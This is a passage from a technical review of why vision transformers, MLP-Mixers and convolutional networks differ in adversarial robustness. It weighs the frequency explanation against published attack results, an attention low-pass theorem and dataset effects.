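The study's closest approach to a controlled comparison is between plain ViT-B/16 and a hybrid with a ResNet stem. The hybrid's transformer part has the same depth and width as ViT-B/16, and both networks were pre-trained on the same 14 million images. The stem raises clean accuracy from 75.7% to 84.0%. It also makes the network more sensitive to the high-frequency part of the perturbation and less sensitive to the low-frequency part. At a perturbation limit of 0.01, the high-frequency part reduces accuracy to 7.3% in the hybrid and 33.4% in ViT-B/16, while the low-frequency part reduces it to 79.0% and 55.8%. Under AutoAttack at a limit of 0.001, the hybrid's accuracy is 27.7%, compared with 39.8% for ViT-B/16.

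Shao and colleagues suggested that the stem learns recurring edges and lines, the fine patterns that, in their explanation, make a network fragile. That is plausible, and the comparison fits the frequency explanation well. It counts against the idea that attention itself protects the network, since this hybrid has as many attention layers as the plain ViT but is still sensitive to fine detail. The input to the attention layers seems to matter at least as much as the attention.

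They also argued that a larger share of transformer blocks makes a hybrid more robust, because T2T-ViT-24 does better than T2T-ViT-14 (20.8% against 12.9% under AutoAttack at 0.001). But besides its ten extra blocks, T2T-ViT-24 has wider layers and 64 million parameters instead of 22 million. Among the pure ViTs, more blocks did not reliably help. ViT-S/16, with eight layers in this study, was more robust than ViT-B/16, with twelve.

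ConvNeXt-S's robustness relative to the other models depends heavily on the attack. Under PGD with a perturbation size of 0.001, it keeps 42.4% accuracy, well above ResNet50-32x4d's 28.2% and not far below ViT-B/16's 48.9%. Shao and colleagues concluded from this that modern convolutional designs help close the gap with transformers. Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, ConvNeXt's accuracy falls to 15.9%, barely above the ResNet's 13.2%. The two networks also have almost identical high-frequency sensitivity in the table above, so ConvNeXt's PGD result looks like an exception to the frequency explanation, but its AutoAttack result is consistent with it.

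### MLP-Mixer as the hard case

Benz and colleagues judged that MLP-Mixer's accuracy on filtered photographs follows the trend of the convolutional networks rather than that of the ViTs. But under low-pass filtering, the Mixers declined less sharply than the ResNets, though more sharply than the ViTs at bandwidths between 60 and 180. Shao and colleagues' results at a perturbation limit of 0.01 are consistent with this judgement: the high-frequency part of the perturbation leaves Mixer at 6.7% and ConvNeXt at 6.8%.

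If reliance on high frequencies makes a network fragile, Mixer should be about as fragile as a ResNet. Benz and colleagues' attacks give mixed evidence for this prediction. The PGD column below shows the attack success rate for an L-infinity limit of 0.3 grey levels. The last two columns show the L2 size of the perturbation each attack needed, so larger numbers mean a more robust network. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradients to search for the smallest perturbation that works, and the Boundary Attack uses only the network's final predictions.

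| Network | Accuracy without attack | PGD success | Carlini–Wagner size | Boundary Attack size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 90.7% | 63.6% | 0.468 | 3.98 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 85.6% | 68.3% | 0.408 | – |
| Mixer-B/16 | 86.2% | 63.4% | 0.375 | 1.97 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.0% | 86.3% | 0.371 | 1.74 |

Mixer-B/16 is as hard to fool with PGD as ViT-B/16 and much harder than ResNet-50. Benz and colleagues count every wrong answer as a successful attack, even when the network misclassified the image beforehand, so their comparison slightly understates Mixer-B/16's robustness. Of the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, Mixer-B/16 still classifies about 42% correctly afterwards, compared with 40% for ViT-B/16, 37% for the ImageNet-only ViT and 15% for ResNet-50. These percentages assume that images misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified.

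The same correction removes an exception that Benz and colleagues reported. With perturbations limited to 0.1 grey levels, PGD succeeded on 41.1% of images against the larger Mixer-L/16 and 35.8% against ResNet-50, which they interpreted as a sign that Mixer can be less robust to very small perturbations. But these rates include images that the models misclassified before any attack, which were 20% of the images for Mixer-L/16 and 7% for ResNet-50. Of the images each model first classified correctly, Mixer-L/16 still classified about 74% correctly under attack, and ResNet-50 about 69%.

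Shao and colleagues' AutoAttack tests at 0.001 leave Mixer-B/16 with 34.5% accuracy, much closer to ViT-B/16 (39.8%) than to the ResNet (13.2%), so Mixer's result doesn't look like a failure of PGD either. Extra data doesn't explain it, since this Mixer was trained only on ImageNet. It did better than DeiT-B/16 (20.4%), which has the ViT-B/16 architecture but was trained on ImageNet alone with a recipe that relies on data augmentation.

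A network can therefore rely on high frequencies roughly as convolutional networks do and still resist small L-infinity attacks almost as well as a transformer. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, that relying on high frequencies is enough to make a network fragile.

#### Appealing to sensitivity instead of reliance

A defender of the frequency explanation can argue that reliance on high frequencies is a sign of sensitivity, not its cause. Mixer-B/16 is not an exception in its sensitivity to high-frequency perturbations. With the perturbation limited to 0.001, it loses 17 points to the high-frequency part, compared with 9 for ViT-B/16 and 30 for the ResNet. Its overall loss also lies between theirs.

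This is probably the best reply, but it gives up premise 2, since Mixer resembles a ResNet in its reliance but not in its sensitivity to small perturbations. It also weakens the explanation. If most of the damage from an attack on a convolutional network comes from high frequencies, then high-frequency sensitivity is nearly the same thing as vulnerability, and Mixer's lower sensitivity compared with a ResNet still needs explaining.

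#### Questioning Mixer's robustness

Another response is that Mixer resembles a transformer only under an L-infinity limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed almost the same L2 change for Mixer-B/16 as for ResNet-50. The Boundary Attack needed a slightly larger change for Mixer-B/16 than for ResNet-50, but only about half the change it needed for ViT-B/16. By these measures, Mixer behaves as its frequency profile predicts.

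The L2 evidence is inconsistent, however. Benz and colleagues ran another attack that estimates gradients from repeated queries, with an L2 limit of 5. It succeeded on 41% of images against Mixer-B/16, less often than against any other network, including ViT-B/16 (91%). Against the larger Mixer-L/16, it succeeded on 87%. Both query-based tests used only 100 images, and the wide gap between the two Mixers suggests that the 41% figure is weak evidence.

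#### Looking for a cause other than frequency

Mixer and ViT share some properties that have no obvious connection to frequency. Both cut the image into 16-pixel patches and mix information from the whole image in every block. Neither slides the same small filters over every position, as convolutional networks do. Benz and colleagues used their striped-image example to argue that this sliding is partly responsible for convolutional networks' adversarial sensitivity.

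Some of their other measurements suggest that ViTs and Mixers share weaknesses. When they measured robust accuracy for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ViTs and Mixers tended to be robust on the same classes, and each of them beat each convolutional network on more than 945 classes. Perturbations also transferred more easily between ViTs and Mixers than from convolutional networks to either. At a limit of 16 grey levels, perturbations made on ViT-B/16 fooled Mixer-B/16 on 48.8% of images, compared with 28.4% for those made on ResNet-50. Perturbations made on Mixer-B/16 fooled ViT-B/16 on 33.9% of images, compared with 17.7% for those made on ResNet-50.

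These results make a shared cause plausible but do not identify it. Patches alone cannot explain them, because DeiT-B/16 is much less robust than ViT-B/16 even though both use the same patches.

#### Mixer's weakness to universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network on most images. Benz and colleagues made such patterns with a limit of 10 grey levels, over thirty times the limit in the PGD comparison above. Patterns made with access to the target network's weights fooled Mixer-B/16 on 98.6% of images, ViT-B/16 on 93.9% and ResNet-50 on 91.9%. The networks differed more when patterns made on one network were tested on another. Patterns from any other network fooled the Mixers on more than 95% of images. Patterns from the ResNets fooled ViT-B/16 on at most 13.5%, hardly more than the 9.3% it misclassifies without a perturbation.

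Mixer's dependence on fine detail doesn't explain this weakness on its own, although the patterns made on Mixers looked less smooth than those made on ViTs and ResNets. ResNets also depend on fine detail, yet the pattern from Mixer-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 on only 30.6% of images. Perturbation size doesn't explain it either, because the larger image-specific perturbations from ResNet-50 left Mixer-B/16 correct on over 70%. Mixer's fixed mixing weights might let a fixed pattern have a similar effect on every image, though convolutional filters are fixed too. Benz and colleagues had no clear explanation. The result shows that Mixer's robustness is narrow, but it doesn't explain why Mixer resists small PGD attacks.

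### Fourier heat maps

*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* used Fourier heat maps, made from 1,000 ImageNet images, to compare ViT-L/16 with a ResNet-50 and with BiT ("Big Transfer"), a scaled-up ResNet that, like the ViT, was pre-trained on a larger image collection. The ResNet-50 made many errors in the high-frequency region, while ViT-L/16 and BiT were insensitive to most frequencies.

In the same paper, the median error rate across all frequencies was 40.4% for ResNet-50, 16.4% for BiT and 7.6% for ViT-L/16. The 95th-percentile rates were 63.6%, 24.9% and 15.1%. Only the order of the networks is safe to use, because ViT-L/16 gets about 15% of ordinary ImageNet images wrong. Its 7.6% error rate on perturbed images probably reflects a different way of counting errors or an unusually easy sample.

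The ViT has the lowest median error, as the frequency explanation predicts. But BiT, which is purely convolutional, achieves roughly three-quarters of the reduction in median error from ResNet-50 to ViT-L/16. The paper suggests larger pre-training sets and wider networks as reasons, and neither requires attention. A heat map may also reveal little about vulnerability to attacks, since BiT's loss rose faster than the ViT's under PGD.

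### Later tests on other networks

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* filtered adversarial images generated against three transformers (ViT-B/16, DeiT-B and Swin-B, which restricts attention to local windows) and several convolutional networks. The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures are much smaller than those in ImageNet. The main attack was 20-step PGD, limited to a change of 8 grey levels per pixel value.

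For the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was almost the same on clean and adversarial images when the filter admitted only the lowest frequencies. As it admitted higher frequencies, accuracy on adversarial images peaked at about 40% and then fell to zero. For the transformers, accuracy was already 10 to 20 points lower on adversarial images than on clean ones at low frequencies, and the gap widened quickly. FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack gave similar patterns. These results agree with Shao and colleagues' finding that low-frequency content accounts for much of the attack on a ViT, and extend it to other transformers.

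The small images complicate the comparison. A 32-pixel CIFAR image has room for only four 16-pixel patches, so using ViT-B/16 normally requires enlarging the image or shrinking the patches. If the images were enlarged to 224 pixels, all their original content would lie in the lowest seventh of the frequency range in each direction, and "low frequency" would mean something different for the transformers than for a convolutional network running at 32 pixels. The paper also reports a better-controlled test, which keeps all the image content by combining the low frequencies of an adversarial image with the high frequencies of the clean image, but only for ResNet-18 and not for the transformers.

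Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, returned to ImageNet-sized images and added state-space models, a newer kind of network. These models process image patches in sequence and carry a running summary from one to the next, so they can connect distant parts of an image with less computation than attention. The study compared two such families, VMamba and MambaVision (which also contains some attention), with ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt, using PGD attacks on low frequencies, high frequencies or the full range.

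ViTs were the most robust to high-frequency attacks, although every network's robustness fell quickly. This repeats the original result in a comparison with newer architectures. Against low-frequency attacks, the state-space models stayed above 90% even with a perturbation limit of 16 grey levels, and ConvNeXt and Swin did about as well. Against the full-range attack, the state-space models, not the ViTs, were the most robust at small perturbation sizes. This is difficult for the frequency explanation, because the ViTs should have come first if resistance to high frequencies decided overall robustness.

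The ordering also changes with the size of the attack. With a single FGSM step of 8 grey levels, Malik and colleagues measured 24.2% robust accuracy for ViT-B, 30.5% for ResNet-50, 51.2% for VMamba-B and 51.3% for ConvNeXt-B. The advantage ViTs have against quarter-grey-level perturbations therefore does not extend to a large single step. However, one large step is a crude attack, and 20 steps of PGD at the same limit brought every network's accuracy close to zero.

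## Whether self-attention makes a network ignore high frequencies

Researchers usually propose self-attention as the architectural cause in premise 4, because averaging tokens blurs them. The hybrid with a ResNet stem already gives some reason to doubt this, but a theorem supports the idea, and measurements inside trained networks partly support it.

### Attention as averaging

For each token, attention computes a score $p_j$ against every token $j$ in the image. The softmax function converts the scores into weights:

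$$a_j=\frac{e^{p_j}}{\sum_k e^{p_k}}.$$

An exponential is always positive, so every weight is positive, and the division makes the weights sum to one. The weights for all tokens, stacked one row per token, form the attention matrix $A$. If the column $z$ lists the value of one channel at every token, attention turns it into $Az$.

Take three tokens and the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3&0.1\\0.2&0.6&0.2\\0.1&0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

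The constant signal (1, 1, 1) comes out unchanged, as it would for any attention matrix, because the average of equal numbers is that number. The alternating signal (1, −1, 1) becomes (0.4, −0.2, 0.4), so the gap between neighbours shrinks from 2 to 0.6. A second application shrinks it to 0.18. The gentler slope (1, 0, −1) becomes (0.5, 0, −0.5), so it shrinks only by half.

Convolutional filters can have negative weights. For example, the filter (−1, 2, −1) turns a constant signal into zero and makes a long alternating signal four times as large.

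### The low-pass theorem

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, proved that every softmax attention matrix is a low-pass filter in a particular sense. They split a signal into $\mathcal{DC}[z]$, which is the mean of $z$ copied to every token, and $\mathcal{HC}[z]=z-\mathcal{DC}[z]$, which is everything else. An operation $f$ is low-pass if, for every signal $z$,

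$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\|\mathcal{HC}[f^t(z)]\|_2}{\|\mathcal{DC}[f^t(z)]\|_2}=0,$$

where $f^t$ means applying $f$ to its own output $t$ times. The theorem covers $A=\mathrm{softmax}(P)$ for any square matrix of scores $P$, so it doesn't matter how the network computes the scores. The proof runs as follows:

1. Each row of $A$ sums to one, so $A$ leaves the constant signal unchanged. The constant signal is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.
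2. Every entry of $A$ is positive. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the eigenvalue 1 then occurs only once, and all the others are smaller than 1 in absolute value. In the three-token example they are 0.5 and 0.3.
3. Repeated application multiplies each component by its eigenvalue again and again, so everything except the constant component dies away. (The full proof uses the Jordan form of the matrix, in case $A$ has too few eigenvectors.)
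4. What remains has the same value at every token, so its $\mathcal{HC}$ part is zero.

In the example, repeated application takes (1, −1, 1) towards 1/7 at all three tokens. "For every signal" has rare exceptions, such as (1, 0, −1), which keeps a mean of zero as it shrinks, so the ratio is never defined.

A real transformer computes a different attention matrix in each layer. Wang and colleagues also showed that the product of several attention matrices is again a positive matrix whose rows sum to one, so it is low-pass by the same definition.

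This definition is much weaker than the everyday meaning of "low-pass". The $\mathcal{HC}$ part contains everything except the mean, so it includes both brickwork and a sky that brightens slowly towards the horizon. The theorem does not require attention to remove the finer pattern first. For example, suppose four tokens form a ring, and each puts a weight of 0.45 on itself, 0.45 on the token opposite and 0.05 on each neighbour. The alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1) then keeps 80% of its size, while the slower signal (1, 0, −1, 0) vanishes.

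The theorem also describes a limit, whereas ViT-B/16 has only twelve layers. A single attention step can increase variation between tokens. Suppose that, of 196 tokens, one has the value 2, one has the value 0, and the rest have the value 1. If half the tokens put nearly all their weight on the token at 2 and the other half on the token at 0, half the outputs are about 2 and half are about 0. The mean is still about 1, but the L2 norm of the variation around it has grown from 1.4 to about 14.

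### Value weights, residual connections and MLP layers

Attention does more than multiply by $A$. It also multiplies each token's channels by a learned matrix $W_V$, the value weights. For a single layer, Wang and colleagues proved the bound

$$\|\mathcal{HC}[AXW_V]\|_F\le\sqrt{\frac{ne^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}\;\|W_V\|_2\,\|\mathcal{HC}[X]\|_F.$$

Here $X$ holds all channels of all $n$ tokens, $\alpha$ is the largest absolute score, $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $\|W_V\|_2$ is the most that $W_V$ can stretch any vector. The square root in the bound always lies between 1 and $\sqrt{n}$, so the bound guarantees a reduction only when $\|W_V\|_2$ is small. A value below $1/\sqrt{n}$ is always enough, or 1/14 for 196 tokens.

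The other parts of a transformer block loosen the bound further. A residual connection adds the layer's input back to its output, which raises the multiplying factor above 1, so the bound no longer guarantees any decay. The MLP layer that follows attention multiplies the factor again, by the most the MLP can stretch a difference between inputs. Wang and colleagues concluded that high frequencies are still inevitably diluted with depth, reasoning that these components amplify low and high frequencies alike. The upper bounds don't support that conclusion, because they limit how large the variation can be without showing that it shrinks relative to the mean.

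Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, dispute the conclusion directly. They analyse a layer with a residual connection,

$$X_{\ell}=X_{\ell-1}+AX_{\ell-1}H,$$

where $H$ combines the value weights with the projection that follows them. Each component of the signal grows or shrinks by a factor $1+\lambda_A\lambda_H$, where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_H$ are eigenvalues of $A$ and $H$. To see what this does, return to the three-token matrix and let $H$ be a single number $h$. With $h=0.5$, a constant signal grows by a factor of 1.5 and the gap in the alternating signal by 1.15, so the layer smooths. With $h=-0.5$, the constant signal shrinks to 0.5 of its size and the gap only to 0.85, so the layer sharpens. Photo editors use the same trick, since subtracting a blurred copy of a picture from the picture brings out its edges.

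Whether a layer smooths its input depends on learned weights as well as on the softmax. Dovonon and colleagues' theory is also limited, because it concerns infinite depth and leaves out MLP layers and layer normalisation, which rescales each token's channels. They found that negative normalisation weights can reverse the expected behaviour. Among the trained networks they examined, the ImageNet models became smoother with depth, but a small ViT trained on the CIFAR photographs became less smooth.

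More recent papers still disagree. *Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for Dense Prediction* (2025) accepts that attention is a low-pass filter and treats this as a defect. It creates a high-pass filter by subtracting the frequency response of $A$ from that of a filter that passes everything, then mixes the low-pass and high-pass filters in proportions that vary across the image. To counter the smoothing, Wang and colleagues gave each attention head a trainable number that scales the non-constant part of $A$. This raised the ImageNet accuracy of a 12-layer transformer, DeiT-S, from 79.8% to 80.7%, which suggests that ordinary transformers lose some useful information through smoothing, but not much.

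### What happens inside trained networks

Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, measured the effect instead of deriving it. They took the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the feature maps after each layer, averaged the amplitudes over channels, and compared the highest frequency with the zero frequency:

$$\Delta=\log(\text{amplitude at the highest frequency})-\log(\text{amplitude at zero}).$$

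In a ViT on ImageNet, MLP layers raised $\Delta$ and attention layers nearly always lowered it, although early attention layers raised it. Attention also generally lowered high-frequency amplitude in Swin and in PiT, a transformer that reduces the number of tokens in stages. ResNet's convolutions amplified high frequencies. Park and Kim trained the ViT and the ResNet with the same augmentation-heavy recipe, so the training recipe can't explain the contrast between them.

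Dovonon and colleagues dispute that smoothing is inevitable, but their measurements also show attention smoothing. They recorded how each type of layer changed the ratio of non-constant to constant content. Attention lowered the ratio in five of six unmodified vision transformers (by 0.54 in ViT-B and 0.96 in DeiT-B, for example) and left it almost unchanged in ViT-L. MLP layers raised it in five of the six. In practice, attention usually seems to smooth, though it doesn't have to.

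Park and Kim also added random noise in narrow frequency bands to the images. The ResNet lost more accuracy to high-frequency noise and the ViT to low-frequency noise. They inferred that low frequencies are informative for attention and high frequencies are informative for convolution. But this experiment concerns frequencies in pixels, while their other one concerns frequencies in feature maps. A network could show both results without one causing the other. Park and Kim also caution that Wang and colleagues' proof about the softmax matrix doesn't guarantee that whole attention blocks are low-pass.

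Feature maps are also awkward to compare across the two architectures, because the highest frequency a map can represent depends on its size. For a 224-pixel image, the feature maps in ResNet-50 shrink from 56 × 56 to 7 × 7, so their highest frequency falls from 28 cycles per image to about 3. In a ViT with 16-pixel patches, it is 7 cycles per image in every layer.

### From tokens back to pixels

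The main problem with using the theorem to support premise 1 is that variation between the ViT's tokens can only represent waves of up to 7 cycles, because each row has 14 tokens. The image itself can hold waves of up to 112 cycles, and fine texture and sharp edges lie mostly above the 7-cycle limit.

That detail isn't lost, because the patch embedding stores it in each token's channels. A 16 × 16 colour patch contains 768 numbers and a ViT-B/16 token has 768 channels, so the embedding has room to keep everything. To see what attention then does with it, take a wave of $f$ cycles across the image. Pixel $r$ of patch $m$ is at position $x=16m+r$, so

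$$e^{2\pi i f x/224}=e^{2\pi i f m/14}\cdot e^{2\pi i f r/224}.$$

The right-hand factor is the pattern inside a patch, which the embedding maps to channel values. Only the left-hand factor changes from token to token, and it repeats whenever $f$ increases by 14.

| Wave in the image (cycles) | Cycles inside each patch | Cycles across the token grid |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 7 |
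| 42 | 3 | 0 |
| 49 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 107 | 7.64 | 5 |
| 112 | 8 | 0 |

A wave of 42 cycles completes exactly three cycles in every patch, so all patches look alike. The 112-cycle wave also looks the same in every patch. If an attacker adds such a wave to an image, the linear patch embedding adds the same vector to every token. Even attention that averaged all tokens equally would pass that vector on in full, but it would erase the coarse wave of 3 cycles.

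The table also shows that mixing tokens smooths waves of $f$ and $112-f$ cycles, such as 5 and 107, to the same degree. This holds for any fixed attention matrix because both waves vary between tokens at the same rate. If the network responds more strongly to the coarser wave, the cause must be the patch embedding, the layers that process channels, or the way the attention weights change with the image. The theorem doesn't cover this last possibility because it treats $A$ as fixed, while a perturbation can change the attention scores and therefore $A$.

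Attention can still affect fine detail. Real texture rarely lines up with the patch grid, so it varies between tokens, and averaging across tokens can weaken it. And MLP-Mixer, whose mixing weights can be negative, responds to filtered photographs more like a convolutional network. But the theorem alone doesn't establish premise 1.

Recent papers are more careful about which frequencies they mean. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) makes the same split into an averaging part and a remainder, and specifies that the filtering happens in token-embedding space. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026), which studies how the words of a prompt direct attention over an image, sorts the attention into bands whose highest frequency is that of the patch grid. Applying these results to pixel frequencies requires a further argument about the embedding.

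Much of the difference may arise in the embedding. Shao and colleagues noticed that edges and lines were hard to find in ViT-B/16's first-layer feature maps, which come before attention has smoothed much. The embedding is also worth examining when adversarial fine-tuning changes a ViT.

### Why convolutions might favour high frequencies

The difference could also arise because convolutional networks rely unusually heavily on fine detail. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, base their argument for this on implicit bias. A large network can fit its training images with many settings of its weights, and the architecture influences which of them training finds.

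Their argument starts from an earlier theorem about linear convolutional networks whose filters are as wide as the image. Training such a network favours solutions that use few frequencies, which can be low or high. Ordinary networks use much smaller filters. By the Fourier uncertainty principle, a filter confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a few frequencies, so a small filter cannot respond only to low ones. Shrinking the filters therefore spreads their response into higher frequencies, and should do the same to the features the network learns and hence to the perturbations that fool it. The proof outline uses an upper bound to get from single filters to the whole network, so the argument depends a good deal on the experiments.

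In one experiment, CIFAR-10 images contained a faint hidden signal that indicated the correct class. Every network learned to use the signal when it was at low frequencies, but results differed when it was at high frequencies. There, a linear network with small convolutional filters and three hidden layers reached 98.5% accuracy. A similar network with full-width filters reached 41.0% and a fully connected one 41.2%, about the accuracy such networks reach without the signal.

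The bias seems to need both small filters and the reuse of the same filter at every position. A "locally connected" network, which has small filters but learns separate weights for each position, reached only 54.7%, and its adversarial perturbations contained less high-frequency energy. The bias also depends on the data, because the networks showed no such difference on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little useful fine detail.

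Yun, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral-Adaptive Modulation Networks for Visual Perception*, put more emphasis on filter size. They treated convolution and attention as ways of passing information along a graph of image patches and simulated both with random weights. Small filters let through some middle and high frequencies, while large ones behaved like low-pass filters, much as attention did. On this account, the important difference is how far each operation reaches. However, training can give a large filter weights of alternating sign that pick out fine patterns, so random weights are only a rough guide. ConvNeXt-S, for example, has larger filters than a ResNet but was hardly less sensitive to high frequencies.

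Ortega Caro and colleagues also trained ViTs on CIFAR-10, with patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide, and attacked them with PGD. The perturbations for all three had more low-frequency energy than those for a ResNet-18. The researchers stopped training the ResNet at a similar accuracy of about 80%, though their list of test accuracies gives it 92%. Smaller patches gave higher-frequency perturbations. Filter size could explain this, because a patch embedding is a convolution that applies the same patch-sized filters to every patch, but the smoothing of tokens offers no obvious explanation. When they gave each patch its own embedding weights, the perturbations of every ViT moved to even lower frequencies, although the attention layers kept the same design.

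At the perturbation size tested, PGD still fooled every ViT on at least 99.7% of images, with or without the shared embedding, and the ResNet on 100%.

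## Whether adversarial perturbations are high-frequency

Premise 3, that standard attacks work mainly through high frequencies, is a version of an older belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, trace this belief to two observations. People can't see the perturbations, so researchers assumed they consisted of fine detail. Defences that blurred images or compressed them as JPEGs, both of which remove mainly fine detail, had some early success. But most of those experiments used CIFAR-10, and Maiya and colleagues considered the same defences questionable on larger datasets.

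### A nearly flat spectrum

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* tested the belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency by running PGD against a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network, on every CIFAR-10 test image. The average spectrum of the successful perturbations was roughly uniform across frequencies. The paper also calls these perturbations "more high-frequency in nature", which is true compared with photographs, whose energy lies mostly at low frequencies.

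Gaussian noise also has a flat spectrum, yet it is far less harmful than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. The perturbation's harm comes from how its frequency components combine with one another and with the network's weights, and averaging their magnitudes discards that information. A flat spectrum therefore neither confirms nor refutes premise 3.

The paper's heat maps showed that single waves caused many errors in the ordinarily trained network at all but the lowest frequencies. The paper concluded that an attacker who searched among low frequencies would easily find errors, so removing high frequencies could not make a network robust. The low-frequency attacks by Sharma and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues support this conclusion by showing that an attack can succeed without high frequencies, though an unrestricted attack might still do most of its damage at high frequencies.

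### Differences between datasets

Maiya and colleagues argued that whether adversarial perturbations are high-frequency or low-frequency depends on the dataset. During PGD attacks on ResNet-18, they measured how strongly the network's highest class score responded to each frequency in the perturbation. The response was strongest towards the high frequencies on CIFAR-10, and in the lower-middle range on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet. They reported the same pattern for other architectures, other image sizes and L2 attacks.

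They also ran attacks restricted to one frequency at a time, with a limit of 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-10, attacks at higher frequencies succeeded more often, and adversarial training reversed this order. On the other two datasets, adversarial training did not change the order. As with F-PGD, the sign operation made the restriction imperfect.

Another experiment suggests why the datasets differ. Maiya and colleagues trained 36 networks per dataset while deleting a random share of the coefficients in one of four frequency bands, then tested them on ordinary images. Deleting 90% of the lowest band lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Deleting nearly all of the highest band made little or no difference except on CIFAR-10. ImageNet's labels seem to depend much more on coarse content, although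 this experiment measures what a network needs during training and doesn't test which frequencies it is vulnerable to.

The ImageNet result seems to count against the frequency explanation, since the founding studies of transformers used ImageNet. Shao and colleagues found that the high-frequency part of a perturbation alone reduced a ResNet's accuracy to 3.3%. Much of the apparent conflict between the two results comes from how the papers define low and high frequency. Maiya and colleagues number 64 frequencies in the zigzag order that JPEG uses for blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and call numbers 0 to 32 low. Shao and colleagues' high-frequency part begins at 16 cycles per image in each direction. The table converts some of the numbered frequencies to approximate cycles on a 224-pixel image.

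| Number in the zigzag order | Cycles across, cycles down | Maiya and colleagues | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14, 14 | low | low |
| 12 | 28, 28 | low | high |
| 24 | 42, 42 | low | high |
| 28 | 98, 0 | low | in neither part |
| 51 | 70, 70 | high | high |

A perturbation in the lower-middle range of the first scheme can therefore fall mostly in the high-frequency part of the second. Both papers could be right about ResNets on ImageNet if much of the damage comes from waves of roughly 20 to 50 cycles. Premise 3 would then be true under Shao and colleagues' definition, but the relevant frequencies would be well below the highest an image can contain.

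Image size also complicates the comparison between datasets. A 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image can hold at most 16 cycles in each direction. A pattern that repeats 12 times across the image is near the top of that range, but near the bottom of the range for a 224-pixel ImageNet image. Some of the contrast between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet could therefore come from the units used to measure frequency.

### The network's own frequency bias

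Image size can't be the whole cause, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also differ, though both contain 32-pixel images. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) attacked ResNet-18 networks using 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8 grey levels. They filtered the perturbations and added what remained to the clean images. Their low-pass and high-pass filters keep the same number of coefficients at a given bandwidth, so they compare bands more fairly than Shao and colleagues' unequal blocks.

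The table shows which part did more harm, along with each network's accuracy on clean images before and after a low-pass filter of half the full bandwidth.

| Dataset | Accuracy, unfiltered | Accuracy, half bandwidth | More harmful part of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 46.7% | high-frequency |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.0% | 45.5% | low-frequency |
| Tiny ImageNet | 60.5% | 18.4% | low-frequency |

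The last two rows are direct evidence against premise 3 as a general claim about convolutional networks. They also count against premise 2. The Tiny ImageNet network lost the largest share of its accuracy when the filter removed the upper frequencies, yet the attack hurt it mainly through the lower ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that attacks concentrate on the frequencies a network uses. This case fits that conclusion poorly and better fits their other explanation, that attacks exploit the bands where the network is sensitive. In their Fourier heat maps, the Tiny ImageNet network was much more vulnerable at low frequencies.

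To separate the network's effect from the dataset's, Huang and colleagues trained further ResNet-18s on low-pass-filtered images and attacked them in the same way. They averaged the spectra of the perturbations for 2,000 test images. The perturbations were lower in frequency than those for ordinarily trained networks, and on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet they lay mostly inside a square region of the spectrum that matched the training filter. Perturbations for adversarially trained networks were also lower in frequency. The architecture and dataset were the same in each comparison, so neither can explain the difference.

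Huang and colleagues' experiment shows that the effect in the two-band illustration is large enough to see in real networks. A perturbation's spectrum isn't independent evidence about why a network is vulnerable, because the network's sensitivities shape that spectrum.

### Filtered adversarial images for both architectures

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* makes the most direct claim about the two architectures. It concludes that perturbations harm convolutional networks through their middle and high frequencies, and transformers through their low and middle frequencies. If so, premise 3 is roughly true of convolutional networks, which it was meant to describe, but false of ViTs.

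The main evidence is the gap between accuracy on filtered clean images and accuracy on filtered adversarial images. With the narrowest filters on CIFAR-10, this gap was close to zero for the convolutional networks (ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-28-10, VGG-16 and DenseNet) but already 10 to 20 points for the transformers. The paper reports the same contrast on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

The small gap for convolutional networks is weaker evidence than it appears. Huang and colleagues' ordinarily trained ResNet-18 scored only 17.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images low-pass filtered to a quarter of the full bandwidth, where guessing would give 10%. A perturbation can't lower accuracy much further, however harmful its low frequencies are. Benz and colleagues found that transformers usually tolerate low-pass filtering better, which leaves them more accuracy to lose. The problem is worse on Tiny ImageNet, where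 Huang and colleagues' network scored 3.0% at the same fraction of the bandwidth. This may be why *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation* found little low-frequency damage there, while Huang and colleagues, who left the image content intact, found a lot.

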